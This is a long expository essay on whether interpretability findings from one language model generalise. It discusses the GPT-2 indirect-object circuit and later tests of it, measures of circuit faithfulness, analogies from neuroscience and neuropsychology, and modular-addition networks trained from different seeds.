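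The five axes can make a request for more models precise. A reviewer who asks to see the noun phrase heads in Llama could want evidence that Llama has heads with the same function, that they occur at a similar depth, or that they connect to the same kinds of heads. An author who claimed only a shared function should not have to show the other two. The answers can also differ across axes. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in different seeds of the same models and found that their timing was much more consistent than their position.

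Trott also offers a rule of thumb for predicting which mechanisms will recur in other models. Good candidates work directly on tokens and have an obvious use in predicting the next one. A head that attends to the previous token easily qualifies. Noun phrase heads are less certain because "noun phrase" is a linguist's category that a model may not use. The rule relies heavily on the example of induction heads, but researchers who have studied only one model can use it to argue for a broader claim before anyone has tested a second.

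### Whether interpretability needs to generalise

Trott considers several objections, and the most basic is that interpretability is idiographic. If researchers only want to understand particular models, they don't need to generalise. Trott replies that the field does seem to want general knowledge, since a prominent goal is to find universal circuits. Olah and colleagues argued that universality would also make the work far more manageable.

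This reply is convincing about the field as a whole but less so about individual papers, and the objection still holds for a paper that claims only to describe one model. Some researchers can describe single cases while the field looks for general laws, and later researchers can compare those descriptions. The argument from manageability also gives researchers a reason to hope for universality, but it doesn't make universality any more likely.

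A more practical objection is that automation will remove the need to generalize from one model to another if software can find the circuit in any new model within hours. Trott accepts that this could reduce guesswork, but expects a theory of generalization to remain useful. Researchers would have descriptions of many models and need a vocabulary for comparing them, and being able to say what makes two models alike would itself be a sign of progress.

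The limits of circuit-discovery software provide a stronger defence of single-model studies. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested automatically discovered circuits on variants of the same task. For each pair of variants, the researchers checked whether the circuit found on each variant remained faithful on the other. Both circuits passed in only 43 of 136 pairs, only one passed in 86, and neither passed in seven. When the researchers deliberately mixed two tasks, existing software could combine their separate mechanisms into a single circuit.

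These failures occurred within individual models. So if software returns different circuits for GPT-2 and Llama, the models may really differ, or the prompts may have brought out different mechanisms in each. Software also cannot analyse a model that does not exist yet, and predicting future systems is one of the main reasons to want general findings.

Another objection is that the question is too hard to study, because most developers do not release models trained with different seeds or copies saved during training. Trott agrees that it is hard but points out that this does not make the question less important. Researchers can use the open Pythia and OLMo 2 models, and they do not need to test every axis in every study. A comparison of positions, for example, does not require copies from earlier in training.

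### How much evidence more models add

A made-up example shows how much a researcher can learn from extra models. Suppose that an unknown share *p* of all language models has a certain mechanism, and that before looking, the researcher considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The researcher then examines *n* models chosen at random and finds the mechanism in all of them. The probability that *p* is below some value *x* is now *x*ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives a lower bound that the researcher can be 95 per cent sure *p* exceeds:

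lower bound = 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1))

With one model, the bound is about 0.22, so the mechanism could easily be absent from most models. With five models, it rises to about 0.61.

This assumes that the five models are unrelated. Real models often share an architecture, training data or a developer, so finding a mechanism in one makes it more likely that the next has it too. Statisticians face the same problem when they survey several members of one household. If *r* is the correlation between any two models, the effective number of models is:

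effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For five models with a correlation of 0.6, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5. Putting that number into the first formula gives a rough lower bound.

| Models examined, all with the mechanism | Effective number | Lower bound on the share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 2 unrelated | 2 | 0.37 |
| 5 unrelated | 5 | 0.61 |
| 5 with a correlation of 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
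| 100 with a correlation of 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.32 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent models cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so a hundred similar models provide less evidence than two unrelated ones. A reviewer who asks for three more sizes of the same model family may therefore be asking for a lot of work that adds little support to a claim about language models in general. One model with a different architecture and different training data could add more.

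Nobody knows the real correlation, and it probably depends on the mechanism. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares the internal representations of different language models on a scale where 1 means the greatest similarity. The average similarity was 0.875 in the layers before the models settled on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The paper concludes that findings about how models process their input should carry over between architectures, but findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not.

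In the same paper, interfering with the most influential attention head changed the output in 43 to 63 per cent of cases in models with multi-head attention, the older design. It did so in 20 per cent of cases with grouped-query attention, a newer design in which heads share some of their calculations. Most published circuit research has studied models with the older design, so results from five more of them would only weakly support a claim about newer systems.

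The prediction about early layers is less secure than it seems from the similarity score. Two models can represent the same information but use it differently, and the paper found shared features that did not cause the models' answers. Researchers have to intervene in both models to learn whether a circuit carries over from one to the other.

### Similar rhythms from different circuits

Neuroscientists have studied to what extent different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) examined the pyloric rhythm, in which nerve cells in a lobster's digestive system fire in a fixed order. They simulated 20,250,000 versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, using five or six variants of each cell and varying the strengths of the seven synapses, or connections, between the cells.

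About 20 per cent of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, comparing 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. The 452,516 circuits that passed, 2.2 per cent of the total, differed widely in their settings. Six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to extremely strong. The seventh was weak in nearly all the successful circuits, as it is in real lobsters.

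Measuring a single lobster would show the strengths of all seven synapses but not which of them mattered. Finding that out required comparing many circuits. For interpretability, this means that an accurate account of one network can mix essential features with accidental ones, and good performance on the task does not show which are which.

The analogy has limits. All the simulated circuits started from the same wiring diagram, so they could count as one mechanism with different settings or as many mechanisms, depending on the level of detail. Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that fewer circuits might pass if they had to keep working under changing chemical conditions, as real ones do. Language models have to perform many tasks with the same components, which might similarly limit the circuits they can use. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether large collections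 of simulations can settle how much real neural circuits vary.

### The dispute over single patients

Psychologists have had a similar argument about studies of individual people. Cognitive neuropsychologists try to learn how the healthy mind works from what people with brain damage can and cannot do. In *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (1986), Alfonso Caramazza argued that only studies of single patients allow valid inferences about normal cognition, which is almost the opposite of a reviewer's demand for more cases. No two patients have exactly the same damage, and an average over a group may describe none of them.

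The argument depends on strong assumptions, which Fischer-Baum and Campana set out in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017). The mind must consist of separate modules, and local brain damage must be able to impair one module while sparing others. All people must have roughly the same mental architecture. Damage must remove or impair existing functions without creating substantially new ones.

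Neuropsychologists generalise from one patient to everybody by assuming a shared architecture, which they also call universality. In a variation on the earlier made-up example, a researcher thinks it equally likely that all models share a mechanism and that only one in ten has it. Finding it in a single randomly chosen model raises the probability that all models share it from 50 to 91 per cent. If the researcher already believes strongly enough in universality, one case is nearly sufficient, but most of the confidence comes from that prior belief.

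*Botallo's error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption* (Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito, 2017) illustrates the danger of generalizing from a few cases with a mistake by the surgeon Leonardo Botallo. In 1564 he announced the discovery of a channel in the heart. The channel normally disappears after birth but had persisted in the few hearts he examined. His observation was probably accurate, but he mistook an anomaly for normal adult anatomy.

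Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, defended group studies against Caramazza's claim that only studies of single patients could provide valid evidence. They thought it more useful to ask how to form general concepts that help cognitive theory than to choose between the two kinds of study.

Later work showed that each method can answer questions that the other cannot. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, describe a theory that trouble with the sounds of words causes trouble reading invented words. Across patients, the two problems tended to occur together. But one patient, H.B., had severe difficulty with the sounds of words and still read invented ones with normal speed and accuracy. This case was enough to show that the first problem does not always lead to the second,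 provided the result was reliable and H.B. was not using an unusual strategy.

Other predictions are about relationships across patients. One model of speech implied that patients who made a higher proportion of errors of meaning should also make a higher proportion of sound errors that happened to form real words. A study of one patient could not test this. Nickels and Howard studied a series of patients and did not find the expected relationship.

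Larger samples are also needed to find out how common something is. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule* reports on 64 patients with damage to a brain region involved in visual recognition. Problems confined to one category, such as faces or words, were unusual. A single patient with such a problem can show that it exists, but not whether it is typical.

Researchers who study neural networks have some advantages over neuropsychologists. They can choose which component to damage, repeat the experiment on an identical copy, and train sister models to test universality instead of assuming it. But they face a problem much like one that critics of neuropsychology raise. Backup heads can take over for an ablated component, so the damaged network is not simply the original with a piece missing.

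Single-patient studies have become harder to publish, even though researchers still cite and teach them. *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data* (Medina and Fischer-Baum, 2017) reports that the journal *Brain* had stopped considering them. It also describes incentives that interpretability researchers would recognise. One patient can take months or years of work and usually yields a single paper, which is a particular problem for young researchers who need publications to get a job. *Nature Neuroscience* still considered exceptional cases and compared the standard to finding a talking pig. One talking pig would prove that pigs can talk, but a careful study of how an ordinary patient reads would not meet that standard, however much it explained.

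## One circuit in GPT-2 small and its later tests

The best-known single-model case study of a language model explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Other researchers have since tested this circuit in many ways, and their results show what kinds of mistake a study of one model can contain and which checks find them.

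### How the model picks the name

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Each sentence introduces two people and then repeats one of them as the giver. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time. The main measure was the logit difference, the correct name's score minus the repeated name's, which averaged 3.56.

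A simple algorithm is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues proposed that seven classes of attention heads carry out these steps. A head "attends" to a position in the text when it draws information from there.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
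| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record where it was |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same job by a different route, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from the repeated subject, "John" |
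| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers stop working |

The counts come from the preprint. In the version published at ICLR, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) count 28 heads, again in seven classes.

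### Working backwards from the answer

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, a more precise form of activation patching. Ordinary patching replaces a head's output for every later component, while path patching replaces only what the head sends to one chosen destination and holds the other attention heads at their original outputs. They took the replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names, which have no repeated name and no single right answer.

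Wang and colleagues started their search at the model's output. Only a few heads in the last layers affected the answer directly, and these were the name movers and negative name movers. The researchers then looked for heads that influenced where the name movers attended and found the S-inhibition heads. From there, they traced back to the heads that detect the repetition.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested what each class of heads does. If the name movers copy names, then feeding them a name should raise that name's score. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

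The S-inhibition heads were harder to interpret. They could steer the name movers away from the word "John", or away from the place where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities by patching in outputs from altered sentences. Some had random names in the same pattern, and others had the two names in swapped positions. A simple sum approximated the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

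Each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when the name is random. The position of the repeated name matters more than twice as much as the name itself. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" then had the higher logit.

### What a quick search would have missed

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had overlooked any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, even though the name movers had seemed to produce the answer. Other heads had taken over, and the eight with the largest effect were labelled backup name movers. An automated search of the intact model could easily have missed them.

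Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them, but they did not test this. Testing it would require models trained with and without dropout, so a reviewer would be right to ask for more models here.

The negative name movers were also unexpected, since they make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce the penalty for confident mistakes during training. Researchers already knew induction heads as heads that continue repeated sequences, but in this circuit they mainly supply the location of the earlier "John". A study that identified them only by their usual behaviour would have misdescribed their role.

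### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit on three criteria. In the table, *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit, and *F* is the average logit difference when the researchers ablate everything outside a given set of components. *K* is a group of heads in the circuit, and ∖ means "without".

| Criterion | What it requires | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
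| Faithfulness | The circuit alone performs like the model | Gap between *F*(*M*) and *F*(*C*) | 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's score |
| Completeness | The two still perform alike after losing the same heads | Gap between *F*(*M* ∖ *K*) and *F*(*C* ∖ *K*), for every *K* | Up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | Every head contributes, at least once certain others are gone | Change in *F* from removing one more head after removing *K* | At least 1% of the model's score for every head |

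Completeness is the hardest of these criteria to satisfy. If a model contains two identical circuits that can each do the task, a researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score but miss half the mechanism. Removing that circuit reveals the mistake, because the model can still do the task.

There were too many groups of heads to test them all. Removing random groups or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the full model produced only small gaps between their scores. A search for the worst case found groups whose removal produced gaps as large as 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's normal score. The circuit therefore leaves out something that the model can use.

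A comparison with a simpler circuit shows how little faithfulness establishes by itself. Wang and colleagues built the simpler circuit from 13 of the heads, without any backups or negative name movers. Its gap from the model's average was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. The full circuit did better only on the completeness tests with random groups and whole classes, and both circuits had large gaps in the worst-case search.

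The circuit also led to a prediction about new sentences. If the model uses repetition to find the answer, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead did not increase errors, so the extra length was not the cause. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

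### What Wang and colleagues claimed

In the abstract, Wang and colleagues attribute the circuit only to GPT-2 small. They also present the work as evidence that researchers can understand large models in this way, although they note that the leading models of the time were already orders of magnitude larger.

In the discussion, they went further and argued that close study of one task in one model reveals "phenomena that are likely to be found in broader circumstances". They compared this to how biologists learn general lessons from a few well-studied species. They did not test this expectation beyond a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, which suggested more complex behaviour in that model.

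The researchers acknowledged that they had not studied the feed-forward blocks, although ablating all of them after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. They also acknowledged that they did not know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

### Repeating Mary

Step two of the algorithm removes every repeated name, so no name is left when both occur twice, as in the confusing sentences. Yet GPT-2 small still usually answers correctly. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated how it does so in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They generated three sets of 200 prompts, in which "Mary" occurs once, twice or three times before the blank, and compared the full model with the original circuit.

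| Times "Mary" occurs | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | None needed |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The figures are logit differences. The full model's logit difference fell each time "Mary" was repeated, but the circuit's barely changed. On the longest prompts, the circuit's logit difference was more than two and a half times that of the model it was supposed to explain.

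This turned out to be a side effect of ablating every connection outside the circuit. In the original sentences only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes the connections that carry information from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads, but not those from a second "Mary". When both names are repeated, those heads normally receive information about both. Inside the isolated circuit they receive it only for "John", the name to avoid, so the ablation itself supplied the answer.

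Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits the model actually uses on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. Adding ten connections for a second "Mary", and ten more for a third, brought the circuits to 77 and 79 per cent of the full model's score. They also found one previous token head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first, which helps explain why the model does better when "Mary" precedes "John".

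They concluded that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is a fair description of the heads, which largely kept their roles. The three-step algorithm did much worse, because it predicts failure on sentences that the model can usually complete. Wang and colleagues had identified the right parts for these prompts but summarised them with too simple a rule.

Adding the words "Mary was happy" to the original sentences exposed the problem without a second model. Repeating the study on a larger network with the unmodified sentences would not have exposed it, because it arises only when both names are repeated.

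### A neuron that seemed to mean three things

Narrow data can mislead researchers about single neurons as well as circuits. Researchers often try to work out what a neuron represents by finding the sentences that activate it most strongly and looking for something they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) applied this method to the last layer of BERT with 624,712 sentences from four sources.

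Neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs when tested on questions from Quora. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, it responded to those that began with a date and described a historical event. On sentences from novels, the top examples included people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have explained the neuron confidently, but the explanation would have depended on the dataset.

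Other neurons behaved similarly. Annotators looked at the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of cases. They agreed in only 14 per cent of cases when shown random groups of sentences, so they were not just seeing patterns everywhere. For the chosen neurons, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

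The most useful control was a set of random directions, each an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons. The top sentences for these directions showed a pattern 82 per cent of the time, although nobody would expect the directions to stand for a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by BERT's placing similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the top sentences for the same direction differ between datasets.

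Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. Reviewers who ask for generality often want both more datasets and more models, but this study supports only the request for more datasets. A researcher who ran the Quora questions through five other language models might have found a neuron for song titles in each.

### How the method changes the score

The 87 per cent faithfulness score for the GPT-2 circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices researchers make when they ablate part of a transformer, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace the missing output with, and whether to treat each position in the text separately. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two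 had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then varied how the GPT-2 circuit was tested. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which matches the description better, the median score rose well above 100 per cent. Scores were lower when they replaced the ablated outputs with those from another sentence instead of an average, and also when they ablated at every position in the text. Even the order of the two names affected the score.

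The arithmetic matters too. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then calculated the percentage. Miller and colleagues also calculated a percentage for each sentence and then averaged those, which gave much higher scores. A made-up example with two sentences shows how this can happen:

| Sentence | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 75% |
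| B | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

The circuit looks perfect if the researcher compares the averages and far too strong if they average the percentages, but it matches the model on neither sentence. The real circuit in GPT-2 small was also faithful on average but not on many individual sentences, and its score reached tens of thousands of per cent in a few extreme cases. Miller and colleagues urge researchers to report the worst cases as well as the average.

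Miller and colleagues tried to settle which method is correct by using tiny transformers whose mechanisms were already known, because researchers had compiled them from written programs instead of training them. One of these models calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. A connection in this model carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. If researchers replace the connection's output with zeros, the model loses that information and fails, so the connection belongs in the circuit. If they replace it with the connection's output from another input, nothing changes, and the connection seems unnecessary.

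Both answers are correct, but to slightly different questions. In the GPT-2 example, ablating with zeros would include the components that determine that a name should come next. Ablating with an average over similar sentences preserves that information and finds the components that determine which name. Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a circuit requires specifying the ablation as well as the set of prompts.

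If one team reports 87 per cent for GPT-2 small and another reports 60 per cent for a different model, the gap may come from the models or from how each team chose to measure them. A reviewer who asks for a second model should therefore ask for the same measurements on both.

### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced these scores with statistical tests that a circuit can fail. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

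- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about half the time, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant connection matters, they added random paths to the circuit and removed parts of those.

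The tests covered two compiled circuits and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers. The discovered circuits include the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in code documentation, and the greater-than circuit, which completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
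| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The names circuit failed all three tests, but some of these failures are less damaging than they look. A circuit that achieves 87 per cent of the model's score will probably fall slightly short of the model on most sentences and so fail the equivalence test. The minimality result does not contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because they tested whether each head contributes, while Shi and colleagues tested each connection. About 20 per cent of the connections could be removed without much effect on faithfulness, compared with about half for the greater-than circuit.

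Easier tests compared the circuits with random ones. The names circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90 per cent of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. Wang and colleagues had clearly found something real, although their circuit was incomplete and larger than it needed to be.

Shi and colleagues also found that, with one method of ablation, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the names circuit alone. The size of the damage therefore doesn't reliably measure how much of the mechanism a researcher has found. Large damage from an ablation is one of the most common kinds of evidence for a circuit, but it is weak evidence unless the researcher compares it with suitable controls.

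### Thousands of explanations for one small network

All these tests assume there is a correct circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this assumption on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

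A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and combine the results. An explanation should identify which method the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

Méloux and colleagues checked every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each had 536 valid interpretations on average, where an interpretation assigns every neuron a logical step that fits its activity. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

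They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that behaved like each step. They tested each match by changing the value of a step and checking whether the network responded as the algorithm would. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements within the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks in this experiment had exactly one interpretation. A partial test on a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones found 3,209 valid circuits in the network's last few layers alone.

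It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. In their experiments, networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations, although the improvement levelled off after four operations. A language model's many tasks might narrow the explanations in the same way.

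They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If a researcher only wants to predict or control a model, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. It is not enough if they claim to have found the algorithm the model uses. Testing a second network would not help much with that claim, because that network would have thousands of possible explanations too. The researcher needs stricter tests that eliminate some of the candidate explanations for the first network.

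### Different circuits, same mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in real language models. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a simple copying task. Each prompt is a string of unrelated words that ends by repeating its first five, and the model has to supply the word that followed them the first time.

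They varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. For each of five conditions, including a mixed one, they ran automated circuit discovery three times on each model, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and those for rare words were consistently larger. These differences alone would have suggested that the models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

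Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other kinds of words. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one kind also helped with the others. A core of connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Even with the same kind of words, repeated searches returned different circuits that worked equally well.

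The likely cause is redundancy. If two connections can do the same job, software that cuts connections one at a time will remove one and then have to keep the other, and small differences in the prompts can determine which one it keeps. Makou and colleagues call the result "phantom specialization".

To show that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on which rule a cue signalled. In six of these models, direct ablations had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests found the difference. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to their subjects gave the same result as the copying task in all five Pythia models. The tests could still have missed specialization at particular positions in the text or inside a component.

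They also found that a common shortcut can hide the problem. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from each component in it, including those the search rejected. This shortcut raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Some research on the names task points to real differences in the circuits used for different prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* cites a 2026 study that found multiple circuits for the task and recommended describing circuits for particular prompts. Makou and colleagues discuss another study, which found that different sentence templates produce different families of circuits in GPT-2 small and two other models. There, the same name mover head could carry different signals in different templates and still perform its general role.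 Whether this counts as one mechanism or several depends on how much detail the explanation is meant to capture.

These findings add another reason why finding different circuits in two models does not necessarily mean that their mechanisms differ. The search software may have selected different connections from among interchangeable ones. An author who has to add a second model can only tell whether this explains the difference by first running the search several times on GPT-2 small to see how much the circuits vary within one network.

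### The same flaw in five models

A study of several models can still repeat the same mistake in all of them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined five models from three families (Gemma, Llama and Qwen) on six tasks, including the names task, addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked a model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks by their effect on the answer and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit was the set of components kept for at least half the prompts.

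These circuits passed the usual checks. On a typical task, about 89 per cent of the components that mattered for a single prompt belonged to the shared circuit. For most tasks, ablating the circuit also reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of similar components.

Li and Subramani then ablated the circuit for one task and measured the damage to the others, a control that circuit studies often omit. If the addition circuit is specific to addition, removing it should hurt addition more than removing the circuit for names does. On average, removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than removing the circuits of other tasks. With a second method of ranking components, the difference was 5.4 points.

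The circuits overlapped heavily, which explains much of this. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. On a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical circuits, the circuits that two methods found for the same task scored 0.23, while those that one method found for two different tasks scored 0.56.

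The individual neurons that mattered were specific to the task, but they varied too much between prompts to describe how the model performs it. Ablating a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than ablating those of other tasks, but only about 4 per cent of the neurons that mattered for one prompt belonged to the shared circuit.

These results show that a circuit can matter for a task without being specific to it, so a researcher who claims specificity has to test the circuit on other tasks. They do not show that the name movers in GPT-2 small are general-purpose, because the two studies examined different kinds of circuits. Li and Subramani's circuits came from automated rankings and contained many feed-forward blocks, whereas Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads and tested what each class of head did.

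A reviewer who asked only for more models would not have found this. An author could have met the request by running the standard ablation on all five and reporting consistent, important circuits in each. The agreement would have made the claim look stronger, although the same missing control undermined it in every model. Disagreement between models might have prompted a closer look, but Makou and colleagues' results show that it can also come from the search itself.

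Researchers could test the names circuit harder on GPT-2 small itself by using sentences that repeat both names, trying a different ablation method, or checking whether removing the circuit also breaks addition. These experiments can reuse the same model and much of the existing code, so they fit a conference's reply period better than a second case study does.

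## The same task learned by many separately trained networks

The tests of the names circuit used GPT-2 small as OpenAI released it. They cannot show whether the circuit came from the architecture, the training data or the seed, because none of these varied. To find out, researchers train networks themselves and change one of these at a time. Few researchers can afford to do this with a large language model, so much of the evidence comes from very small networks that learn arithmetic.

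### Addition as rotation

Modular addition works like a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 is 3, the remainder after dividing 15 by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition with 113 numbers instead of 12. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums for training and kept the rest for testing.

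The network learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them by rotation. The 12-hour clock shows how this works:

1. Turn each number into an angle and find its cosine and sine. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees (cosine 0.5, sine −0.866) and 5 is at 150 degrees (cosine −0.866, sine 0.5).
2. Combine these values using two trigonometric identities, which give the cosine and sine of the total angle.
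3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total.

For this sum, the second step gives:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B = (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 therefore scores 1, the answers 2 and 4 each score 0.87, and the answer 9 scores −1.

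On a single circle, neighbouring answers get similar scores, and the problem is worse with 113 numbers. The network solved it by using five circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. On a circle with frequency *k*, each number is *k*/113 of a full turn from the one before. The score of an answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* is roughly a weighted total over the five circles:

score of *c* ≈ sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

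An answer that is off by 8 gets a score of 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as high as the correct answer's. It gets −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the network. Removing the five frequencies from its output made the network perform worse than random guessing, while removing everything else cut its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70 per cent. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each based on a single frequency, did not change the network's accuracy.

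Understanding the algorithm helped them explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly learns to solve them. They used the five frequencies to track the rotation circuit during training. It formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network was still failing on new sums. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

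They then trained four more networks from different seeds. All four added by rotation, but each used its own set of frequencies.

| Network | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

A paper on the main network alone would have described the algorithm correctly, but its readers could not have known that the number of circles and their frequencies varied between training runs. The researchers distinguished these details from the essential parts of the algorithm by analyzing networks trained with other random seeds. This took much less work than the original analysis because they already knew what to look for.

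### The clock and the pizza

Training one design from five seeds could not show whether other designs would learn the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers modulo 59 and found that the algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. The rotation algorithm, which they called the clock, has to multiply a value from one number by a value from the other. Attention heads can do this because the weight they give each position depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues removed this ability from one network by fixing its attention to give every position the same weight.

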